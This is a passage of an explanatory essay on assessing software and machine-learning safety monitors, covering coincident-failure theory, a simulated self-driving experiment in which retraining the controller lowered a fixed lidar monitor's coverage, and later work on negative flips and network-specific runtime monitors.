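Popov and Strigini took their approach from earlier work on a different design. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions side by side. They expected the versions to fail independently, so that two would rarely fail together.

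Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that this hope was unfounded even if the teams never communicated. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification, and they defined θ(x) as the proportion that would fail on input x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

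P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty, and it cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if the difficulty θ is the same for practically every input. As Rushby explains in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, if one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

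Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, give a toy example with five possible demands. One accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four range from fairly easy to hard. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058 per demand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the actual figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. This ratio of 110 plays the same role as the constant k in Mobileye's argument for separately validated sensors, and it is large here even though the two programs share only the problem they solve.

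Experiments confirmed that the failures of different program versions are dependent. In the best-known experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues review, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Diversity still helped, as systems of three versions with majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an engineer could not infer the reliability of a particular combination from the average.

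Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. What is difficult under method A may be easier under method B, so there are now two difficulty functions, and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If each of two versions is strong where the other is weak, they can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

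A monitor can take the place of the version written with method B. If we replace θ_B(x), the chance that this version fails on demand x, with 1 − C(x), the chance that the monitor misses a failure on x, Littlewood and Miller's formula becomes Popov and Strigini's. The monitored system is slightly harder to assess because a monitor, unlike a second version, responds to what the component did as well as to the demand. C(x) can therefore change when the component changes, even if the old and new components both fail on x.

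Software engineers widely accepted the negative result for multiple versions but rarely applied the same scrutiny to checkers. Popov and Strigini attribute this to a belief in simplicity, citing Wasserman and Blum's argument that a simple checker must work quite differently from the program it checks and should therefore make different mistakes. This is a good reason to build monitors that work differently from the component, as the lidar monitor does with its separate sensor, but a weaker reason for putting a number on coverage. Two designs with different faults may still both be prone to fail on the same hard cases, and a partial monitor can miss a hazard without having any fault. Rushby describes a way to avoid the covariance for monitors simple enough to be fault-free, but it multiplies the component's failure probability by a different property of the monitor, not by its miss rate.

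### Coverage measured with artificial faults

Engineers have also long had too few hazards to test monitors on in ordinary software and hardware, and they usually address this with fault injection. They introduce faults into the component, run it, and count how many of the resulting failures the monitor catches.

In Popov and Strigini's model, fault injection replaces the real component with altered versions, or "mutants", each of which has all the real component's faults plus an artificial one. The test correctly measures coverage of the mutants' failures, but the artificial faults may produce different wrong outputs from the real ones. A monitor might catch 99% of the errors that an experimenter thought of but few of those that the component actually makes. Popov and Strigini do not claim that coverage must differ between the mutants and the real component, but they object that engineers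 who apply the mutants' figure to the real component need an argument about how far off it is likely to be, and that published experiments usually lack one.

They describe one case in which such an argument exists. Cosmic rays occasionally strike a computer and corrupt its memory or calculations. Testers can expose the computer to much stronger radiation than it will meet in service, with the same mix of particles spread over the hardware in the same way. Faults then occur far more often, but there is no reason to think the checker will catch a different proportion of them. The argument can fail under very strong radiation, because a new fault may strike before the system has dealt with the last one. Testers can check for this by comparing the time between faults with the time the system takes to respond.

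The radiation argument works because physics determines where the faults occur, and testers can reproduce that distribution. But the result applies only to the computer with the software it was running. Popov and Strigini note that coverage can in principle change if engineers load different software, and a retrained network is different software. A corrupted memory cell that made the old network miss a pedestrian might have no effect on the new one or cause a different mistake.

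No comparable law governs mistakes in design or training. Popov and Strigini examine dependability benchmarking, in which testers inject the same set of common software faults into competing products and rank the products by how well they cope. Many researchers distrust the resulting coverage figures but trust the ranking. Popov and Strigini reject both, because the best product could happen to have the worst mutants (the versions with injected faults). They still consider fault injection useful for debugging a checker and as a minimum test, since a product that cannot handle certain basic faults is inadequate.

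The same objection applies to the sources of hazards that would make separate assessment of a self-driving car affordable. Hazards staged on a test track reflect what the test designers thought of. A simulator can present a wide range of situations, but some controller has to respond to them, and the resulting hazards are specific to that controller. Using an older, worse controller repeats the error in the two-version example, though it is the most tempting option because its mistakes are at least real.

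Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, added automatic output checks to thousands of programs that entrants in a programming contest had written to the same specifications. The checks were most effective for unreliable programs. For more reliable programs, the checks helped relatively little compared with other measures, notably running several different versions. If driving monitors behave similarly, coverage measured on an immature controller will tend to be too high for a mature one. But small contest programs differ greatly from neural networks that drive cars, and the study compared programs by different people, not successive versions of one program.

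Popov and Strigini accepted that a method based on a wrong assumption may still be accurate enough for some kinds of system, and they asked researchers to find out which kinds by comparing predicted coverage with coverage in real operation. There was little evidence for learned controllers. Terrosi and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2022 and found no earlier study of how improving an ML component affects its monitor.

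## An experiment in which a safer controller made the vehicle less safe

To fill this gap, Terrosi and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated car. They saved its learned controller at five stages of training, left its lidar braking monitor unchanged, and measured the hazard rate, coverage and accident rate at each stage. They found that improving the controller could lower the monitor's coverage and even raise the car's accident rate, and presented the results in September 2022 at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, in Munich. They also wanted to know what contributed to these effects, but the causes remain much less clear because the paper doesn't break down the crashes by type.

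### The car and its test routes

The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. Its controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn a higher numerical reward. The researchers saved the weights at five points during a single training run, producing controllers C1 to C5. Higher-numbered controllers had more training but did not necessarily drive better.

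The monitor, which contained no machine learning, compared two successive lidar scans to track the objects ahead and estimate how fast the car was approaching them. It used this estimate to calculate the safe braking distance. The monitor's software stayed the same throughout, so any change in coverage beyond random variation had to come from the controller.

CARLA offers 150 starting points in its city. From each one, the researchers laid out a route through 15 other randomly chosen points and set it up at four levels of difficulty. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or twice as many of both. The researchers used four random seeds for each route and level, which made 2,400 scenarios, or 600 per level. Each controller first drove all of them without the monitor, and each run ended when the car crashed or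 reached its destination.

### Why the researchers replayed each run

These first runs gave the hazard rate. Repeating every trip with the monitor on and counting how many crashes disappear can give the wrong figure for coverage. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm a minute before the car would have hit a van at a junction. The car brakes and reaches the junction several seconds late, after the van has gone. The crash has disappeared, but the monitor never had to deal with the hazard. The delay could equally bring the car into the path of a different vehicle.

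Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded the starting conditions of each trip and every command the controller gave, then replayed the trip exactly. During the replay they logged the monitor's alerts but kept the brake disabled until two seconds before the recorded crash, and they counted any alert before that point as a false alarm. After that point, an alert applied the brake. If the car avoided the collision, they counted a successful intervention and ended the run; otherwise they counted an accident.

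The researchers based the two-second limit on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to react and the distance needed to brake. At top speed, the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. They reran the full simulation instead of only feeding the recorded lidar data to the monitor, to test whether the car would stop and not only whether the monitor would raise an alert.

With this setup, h(1 − c) gives each controller's accident rate exactly, so the experiment tests only whether c can be carried over from one controller to the next.

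### From C2 to C5

Training improved the controller, but not steadily. At the default level, the hazard rates of C1 to C5 were 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 crashes per kilometre. C3 and C4 were worse than C2 at all four levels. A maker who released only versions with a lower hazard rate than the one in use would therefore have released C1 and C2, held back C3 and C4, and then released C5. Such a maker would have considered the update from C2 to C5 a clear improvement.

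| Traffic | Controller | Hazard rate per km | Coverage | Accident rate per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Default | C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | C2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | C5 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | C2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 |
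| Twice as many of both | C5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.220 |

At every level, the hazard rate and coverage fell, but the accident rate rose. The rise was largest with twice as many vehicles. There, C5 on its own would have crashed 26% less often than C2, but when each was paired with the monitor, the car crashed 18% more often with C5 than with C2.

At the default level, C2 produced 0.38 hazards per kilometre that the monitor caught and 0.12 that it missed, while C5 produced about 0.165 and 0.125. The controller had improved a great deal, but on balance only in situations where the monitor would have stopped the car anyway. With twice the vehicles, caught hazards fell from about 0.52 per kilometre with C2 to 0.31 with C5, while missed hazards rose from 0.17 to 0.20. C2's mistakes happened to be of a kind the monitor was good at catching, and the covariance in Popov and Strigini's formula measures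 this match between controller and monitor.

Suppose the maker had assessed the two parts separately, measuring coverage with C2 and then only the hazard rate of C5. Averaged over the four levels, the car with C2 had 0.154 accidents per kilometre. Combining C5's hazard rates with C2's coverage would have predicted 0.107, an improvement of about 31%. The actual rate with C5 was 0.174, which is 13% worse than with C2, so the prediction was 39% too low.

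In the first update, from C1 to C2, the hazard rate at the default level almost halved while coverage stayed at 0.76, so reusing the old coverage would have given exactly the right accident rate. At the other levels, coverage rose by at most four percentage points. An engineer who tested premise 3 on this update would have found that it held, and could then have relied on it for C5.

The accident rate could also rise between neighbouring versions while the hazard rate fell. With twice the pedestrians, C4 had a slightly lower hazard rate than C3 (0.64 against 0.68 per kilometre), but coverage fell from 0.70 to 0.66 and the accident rate rose from 0.204 to 0.218. Reusing C3's coverage would have underestimated C4's accident rate. With twice the vehicles, coverage rose slightly from C3 to C4, so reusing C3's coverage would have overestimated C4's accident rate, at 0.229 instead of 0.213.

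### What the researchers concluded

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that when a system pairs an ML component with a safety monitor, the whole architecture needs a joint quantitative assessment each time the component changes. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing the parts separately.

They offer the experiment as proof that such reversals can happen, in case anyone thinks the problem possible "only in theory", and they argue that a safety case cannot simply assume the problem will not occur. They do not claim that reversals will be common or rare in real cars, and they do not expect their numbers to apply to any real vehicle.

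This conclusion is modest, but it undermines separate assessment as a general method. Premise 3 has to hold for every update a maker applies it to, and here it failed for an update that looked like a large improvement. A maker who still wants to reuse an old coverage figure needs a specific reason to believe that coverage has not fallen with the new update.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

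The controller was very immature. At the default level, C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own and about once every 8 kilometres with the monitor. The researchers accepted this because a good controller would have produced too few crashes to count. But a network at this stage is still learning basic skills, so the kinds of mistakes it makes may change much more between versions than those of a mature controller. A mature controller, though, has so few hazards left that a change in kind would be much harder to notice.

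All five controllers also came from a single training run. A second run using the same method but different random numbers might have kept coverage steady or made it fall further, so we can't estimate from this experiment how often an update lowers coverage. Terrosi and colleagues suggest repeating the training many times to find out, and using more thoroughly trained controllers.

The monitor was also weak, missing about a quarter of C2's hazards, far more than a maker would accept in a monitor that a safety case depended on. A better monitor might leave fewer kinds of hazard uncovered, giving retraining less opportunity to do harm. But the higher the coverage, the more a small drop increases the share of hazards missed, in proportion. If an update made a monitor with 76% coverage completely useless, its missed share would roughly quadruple. A fall from just 99.9% to 99.8% would double the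 missed share, and testers would need thousands of hazards to detect the change.

The replay kept the brake disabled until the last two seconds, so the monitor could prevent accidents but could not cause any. Its benefit to every version of the controller was therefore partly built into the method. Outside those two seconds, the monitor paired with C5 raised a false alarm in about 0.6% of simulation steps at the default level, or about one step every 17 seconds at the simulator's ten steps per second. The alarms may have come in bursts, but a real car with this monitor would still have braked needlessly far too often. As a practical consequence of false alarms, Terrosi and colleagues mentioned in a 2021 workshop talk that the emergency brake of a self-driving test car had been disabled before a 2018 accident in Arizona because it might have made the car behave erratically.

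Leaving out these accidents may hide another way training can do harm. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that cause the monitor to brake hard in traffic. The researchers left this effect to future work. In their data, false alarms were no more frequent with C5 than with C2 at any level, so there is no sign that the effect would have made this update worse.

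The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each controller made 600 runs at each level, and a run could contain at most one crash. Even if every run at the default level had ended in a crash, the monitor would have missed only about 144 crashes with C2 and 258 with C5. With counts of that size, chance alone would typically shift the ratio of the two accident rates by about 10%. The 4% rise at the default level is well within that range. It could even come from rounding, because the published accident rates are calculated from hazard rates and coverages rounded to two decimal places. The 18% rise with twice the vehicles could also be due to chance. The average rise of 13% over all four levels is more convincing, because it is up to two and a half times the variation expected from chance. However, the levels used the same routes, so they are not fully independent tests.

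The evidence that coverage fell is much stronger. At the default level, it fell by 19 percentage points. Chance would typically change the difference between two coverage figures by about three points with 600 crashes per controller, and by six or seven with only 100. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against premises 2 and 3, and weaker evidence that the update made the car more dangerous.

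Earlier figures from the same team are also a reason for caution about the size of the effect. In the 2021 talk, the monitor prevented 82% of C2's crashes and 74% of C5's, a fall of only eight percentage points. If these figures applied to the hazard rates published in 2022, the accident rate would stay about the same, because the fall in coverage would almost exactly cancel the improvement in the controller. Separate assessment would still have wrongly predicted a 31% improvement.

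Training did make the car safer from C1 to C5. With C5, the car had 45% fewer accidents than with C1 at the default level, and 16% fewer with twice as many pedestrians and vehicles. A maker who replaced C1 with C5 would have correctly expected a safer car but misjudged the size of the improvement. The reversal appears only in comparison with C2, which had the lowest accident rate of the five controllers at every level.

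### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. A replication would need several versions of one controller, each tested with and without the same monitor. Since the original experiment, several teams have carried out parts of such a replication with much more capable driving models.

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) tested a rule-based emergency brake on a modern learned controller, in a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes. A pretrained neural network detected obstacles, and hand-written rules decided when to brake. Unlike Terrosi and colleagues, they let the car drive freely with the brake active from the start, so the brake could also do harm. In their first set of runs, the brake reduced the number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault from 35 to 12 out of 150. But the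 number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25, and three scenes that had gone perfectly without the brake ended with it in a collision that was the car's fault.

With the brake, 26 of the 35 scenes that had originally ended in a collision no longer ended in one that was the car's fault. By that measure, the brake prevented about three quarters of the collisions. But only nine of those 26 scenes went perfectly. In 11 the car was hit from behind, and in the other six it left the road or its permitted corridor, or made too little progress. A coverage figure that counts only the original crash can therefore look much better than the outcome for the passengers. The number of rear-end collisions is probably too high, because the other vehicles in this simulator replay recorded movements (Gao, Liu and colleagues, *Lao Siji*, 2026) and so do not brake for the car in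 front. Hiratsuka and colleagues had also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, and they tested it with only one version of the controller. Their results add something missing from the 2022 experiment, but they do not test premise 3.

Gao and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of training. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and ran successive versions through a rule-based layer that controls the car's speed. The car failed in 91 of 433 test scenes after a first stage of training on recorded human driving, and in about 35 after further training in simulation. Scenes in which the car left the road or its route fell from 56 to 16, while collisions with something in front stayed at 15.

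This is close to the opposite of what happened between C2 and C5. The further training targeted steering, and a layer that controls speed can do little for a car drifting off the road. Training therefore removed failures that the layer was not preventing, which made the whole car safer. The layer still helped with the hazards it was designed for. When the researchers removed its limit on approaching the vehicle ahead, front collisions with the fully trained version rose from 15 to 76. The study is not a replication, because the layer adjusts speed continuously and, unlike the lidar monitor, depends on the model's own estimate of where the vehicle ahead is. The researchers also scored driving quality and did not measure coverage.

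Other teams have tested different models as the controller instead of successive versions of one model. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a corrective layer that, with the same settings, reduced collisions for three different driving models. For one of them, collisions fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The lidar monitor likewise helped all five controllers, but a layer that helps every controller can still help some much less than others.

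Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a separate collision monitor of the same design for each of four driving models. With each monitor set to catch half of the collisions, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the model. A performance figure for the design would therefore mean little without naming the model. Because each model had its own monitor, the comparison doesn't show how a fixed monitor would perform with different models. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% with a rule-based guard, but only for a single model that they did not retrain.

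*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) did test a fixed safety mechanism at successive stages of training, and the mechanism kept working. It is a layer that corrects the accelerations a learned controller requests for a simulated drone, so that they always stay within a calculated safe set. The layer kept them there even before the controller had learned to navigate a maze. In one test, about two thirds of the requested accelerations were outside the set, but every acceleration the drone received was inside it. The lidar monitor had no comparable guarantee, because it had to recognise a hazard in time and braking then had to be enough. The drone's guarantee also had limits. When the researchers added a sideways gust of wind, some flights left their intended part of the maze although every acceleration was within the set.

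## What retraining changes in the component and in the monitor

Premise 3, that retraining leaves coverage unchanged, did not hold for the simulated car between C2 and C5, even though nobody had changed the monitor. Retraining changes which mistakes the component makes, so the same monitor has to handle different hazards. If the monitor is itself a learned model, or uses internal signals from the network it monitors, retraining can also change how well it responds to the same hazard.

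### A patch and a retrained network

Suppose a conventionally programmed car brakes too late on wet roads because a programmer entered the wrong braking distance. After the programmer corrects the number, a reviewer can trace the effects of the change by finding every function that uses the number and working out when those functions run. The reviewer can then conclude that the car behaves as before on dry roads. The reviewer may still overlook something, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart testing even after a one-line change.

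A learned controller has no single line of code to correct, so the maker fixes the braking by adding examples of wet roads and training the network again. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, and those weights also affect how the car drives in other situations. The retrained car may brake properly in the rain but misjudge a left turn it used to handle in sunshine.

Ordinary training aims to reduce the average error, and according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), that aim does not constrain what the model does on specific inputs. A retrained model can therefore improve greatly on wet roads, make a few new mistakes elsewhere, and still have a lower average error.

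### New failures in better models

Researchers who work on image classification, in which a network assigns each picture to a category, call a new failure a negative flip: the old network got the picture right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If we count both as shares of all the test pictures, then

new error rate = old error rate − positive flips + negative flips.

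A lower error rate therefore shows only that the repairs outnumber the new failures.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured both kinds of flip on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a network called ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, or 439 fewer mistakes per 10,000 pictures. But 489 of the new network's mistakes per 10,000 pictures, nearly a fifth of its total, were on pictures the old network had classified correctly. The new network must therefore have corrected 928 of the old one's mistakes.

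The same effect occurs without a change of network. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same data, the error rates differed by only 0.05 percentage points, yet 6.44% of all pictures were new failures. Training can produce many sets of weights with about the same average error, and each set fails on different pictures. Starting training from the old network's weights did not solve the problem.

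The effect has persisted in models far more capable than these old networks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five updates they focused on, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The new models failed on 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved, which was at least 8% in every update. One such problem was to count the collisions when n cars meet n cars coming the other way. Qwen2.5 correctly answered n², but its successor Qwen3 answered n(n − 1)/2.

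A maker can find new failures on multiple-choice questions fairly well by looking where the old model was unsure. Given one new failure and one answer that stayed correct, the old model was less confident about the new failure 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the update and the set of questions. On HumanEval the figure was between 44% and 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Sheng and Lu also tried measures of how much the outputs had shifted between versions. These helped with some programming and harder mathematics problems, but no measure worked best for every task and update.

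None of these rates applies directly to cars. A wrong label on one picture need not cause a crash, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame may detect the same pedestrian in the next. The rates also count all new failures equally, but in a monitored car a new failure matters much more if the monitor misses it. The rates do show that better average performance is poor evidence that an update has caused no new failures.

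### Training against new failures

Keeping the old network avoids new failures but leaves the existing ones unrepaired. Yan and colleagues therefore wanted the new network to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, penalises the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs. In their standard setting, the penalty is six times as heavy on examples that the old network classified correctly.

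For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, focal distillation cut new failures from 4.89% of pictures to 2.90%, but the new network's error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.32%. A maker who used it would avoid about two fifths of the new failures and lose about a tenth of the improvement in accuracy.

Yan and colleagues reduced new failures to 1.64%, without losing accuracy, by averaging the outputs of 16 networks both before and after the update. The system then had about 16 times as many parameters, and they considered it too computationally demanding for large-scale use. The same problem would arise on a car's onboard computer, which has to produce an answer many times a second.

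New failures are harder to prevent when retraining adds categories. When Yan and colleagues expanded a network from 500 categories to 1,000, new failures among pictures from the original categories reached 8.05%, and focal distillation reduced them only to 7.07%. A car maker would be making this kind of change if it taught a network to recognise electric scooters as a separate category. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses the problem by preserving the margins of the old categories, the lead that the correct category's score has over its rivals. If retraining shrinks that lead, a slight further shift in the scores can turn even a confident, correct answer into a wrong one.

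*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews other approaches, which set a limit on the rate of new failures, possibly zero, and look for the best model within that limit. In practice, researchers have replaced the strict limit with a penalty during training. A system can also keep the old model running and, case by case, choose between the two models' answers or combine them. Sheng and Lu tried a version of this by sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. Only one of the three updates they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because sending a request back can also restore an error that the new model had fixed.

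Even the best of these methods does not guarantee an improvement, which would require that retraining cause no new failures and make no old failures harder to catch. The methods reduce the number of new failures in a test set, but some new failures may be too rare to appear there. A comparison on ordinary pictures can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* describes inputs that both versions classify correctly, but where slight changes by an attacker can fool the new version and could not fool the old one.

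### When a person does the monitoring

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies updates to AI systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may have learned from experience which of a system's recommendations to doubt. After an update, the system is right more often, but some of its mistakes are now in cases where the doctor has come to trust it. The doctor accepts these mistakes, and the two together may do worse than before.

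Bansal and colleagues found, using data from three high-stakes fields, that standard training did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits this method to each user, aiming for more compatibility at the same accuracy.

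The doctor acts as the monitor here, and coverage is the share of the system's mistakes that the doctor overrules. The doctor is as skilled as before but has learned about a system that no longer exists. The comparison with the lidar monitor is loose, because that monitor measures distances and was never fitted to any controller. The comparison is much closer for a monitor that engineers built from one particular network's behaviour.

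### Monitors fitted to one network

Many monitors for learned perception are of this kind, because a simple sensor cannot check whether a network has read a road sign correctly. The simplest use the network's own confidence score and raise an alarm when it drops below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the old network made most of its mistakes with a confidence of 50% to 65%. The retrained network makes fewer mistakes, but with a confidence of 75% to 90%. The monitor's code and threshold have not changed, but it now misses most of the errors. Ferreira and colleagues already consider such monitors worse at detecting a model's errors than at detecting unusual inputs.

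Other monitors read the network's internal activations, the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested one on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They recorded the values in a late layer whenever the network located a runway correctly in training, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box. After retraining, the same layer may represent runways with quite different values. The old boxes could then reject good detections or accept bad ones, so engineers would have to redraw them.

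A monitor can also be a second neural network that has learned when the first one fails. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a classifier of speed-limit signs. They took 4,110 pictures of signs and added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 combinations. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and sorted the combinations into three groups:

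- At 70% accuracy or more, the car may drive normally. This group had 15 combinations.
- Between 40% and 70%, the car must limit its speed. This group had seven.
- Below 40%, the car must hand over control or stop. This group had three.

Finally, they trained the monitor to tell from a picture which group it belonged to, and it was right 92% of the time.

The monitor's only input is the image, but its training labels were based on one classifier's accuracy. If a retrained classifier were more accurate on hazy images and less accurate on blurred ones, some combinations would belong in a different group, but the monitor would still use the old grouping. Vardal and colleagues' method belongs to a wider process in which developers address this by recreating the monitors when they retrain the classifier.

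A monitor can also depend on a particular component without having access to its internal workings. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that forecasts whether an aircraft taxiing by camera will stray more than five metres from the centreline. It uses the component's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent position and conditions such as cloud cover. But it learned to forecast from simulations of a particular component, and a retrained one may cause the aircraft to drift off course in a different way.

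In the most closely linked designs, a single network learns both to give answers and to withhold doubtful ones. Retraining the component therefore replaces the monitor too, so the monitor cannot be held fixed.

### Scoring a monitor on the network's errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives a formal reason to fit a monitor to its network. Let f(x) be the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The scope of the network is the set of inputs it gets right:

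D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts every input in the network's scope and rejects all others. A network with different weights will probably have a different scope, and therefore a different perfect monitor. The two perfect monitors disagree on exactly the inputs that are in one network's scope but not the other's. For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, these were about 14% of all pictures.

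Guérin and colleagues, who wrote *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for such a pair. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version, which treats every input separately and every wrong answer as equally dangerous:

- Safety Gain is the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual Hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
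- Availability Cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects, in other words the false alarms.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the network's error rate, which corresponds to the hazard rate. Coverage is Safety Gain divided by the error rate. Residual Hazard corresponds to the accident rate if every error the monitor accepts would cause an accident.

For example, a perfect monitor for ResNet-18 would always predict correctly, from the image alone, whether the model will misclassify it. No such monitor exists, but we can use the published flip rates to work out what would happen if engineers kept it after switching to ResNet-50.

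| Network guarded | Errors per 10,000 pictures | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3,024 | 0.302 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,585 | 0.210 | 0.049 | 0.093 |

The monitor catches all the errors the two networks share and misses all 489 new ones. Its coverage drops from 100% to 81%, and it raises 928 false alarms on pictures the new network now classifies correctly. An engineer who relied on premise 3 would have predicted no missed errors.

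Researchers often score monitors by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. This is a poor substitute for measuring how well monitors catch a network's errors, because a network may classify an unusual picture correctly and fail on an ordinary one, and it usually misclassifies some of its own training pictures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

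The choice of score matters especially after retraining. If testers score a monitor by how many unusual pictures it rejects, the score does not depend on whether the network's answers are correct. A monitor that uses only the pictures as input would get the same score with any network. Testers could repeat the test after every update, see no change, and conclude that premise 3 holds even though coverage was falling.

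The two kinds of score differed widely when Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to their runway pictures. A monitor for unusual images rejected almost all of the noisy pictures, so it was nearly perfect at detecting noise. But the network had located the runway correctly in 68% of those pictures, so most of the alarms were false.

Even a score based on the network's errors can be too favourable, because it counts errors rather than accidents. Guérin and colleagues tested a monitored pedestrian detector in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, with an Availability Cost of only 0.065. But it prevented half of the collisions, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. In their setup, a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive, so a few false alarms were enough to take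 away most of the driving time. In another example, they judged a drone's emergency landings by the safety of the site it chose. The Safety Gain could then be negative, because a monitor that rejects a good landing site may leave only worse ones.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The runway study gives a recent picture of what such monitors achieve. Dario and colleagues trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. They counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. They gave the network three monitors:

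- A rule-based monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach.
- A monitor for unusual images measures brightness, colour saturation and two other properties, and rejects values that were rare in the training pictures.
- The third monitor is the one with boxes around the network's internal values.

| Monitors in use | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
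|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach limits | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the network's errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures it got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The result is slightly unfair to the first monitor, because the test set included pictures from outside the approach limits, which that monitor is supposed to reject even if the network can handle them. The network was also small, and the researchers judged it by a strict standard of accuracy.

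The monitor that reads the network's internal values caught about as many errors as each of the others, with fewer than half the false alarms, which is the benefit of fitting a monitor to its network. The disadvantage is that whatever disturbs the network can also disturb a monitor that reads it. When the researchers added the heaviest random noise to the pictures, the network failed on 82% of them, and this monitor caught only 6% of the failures, compared with 20% on the normal test set.

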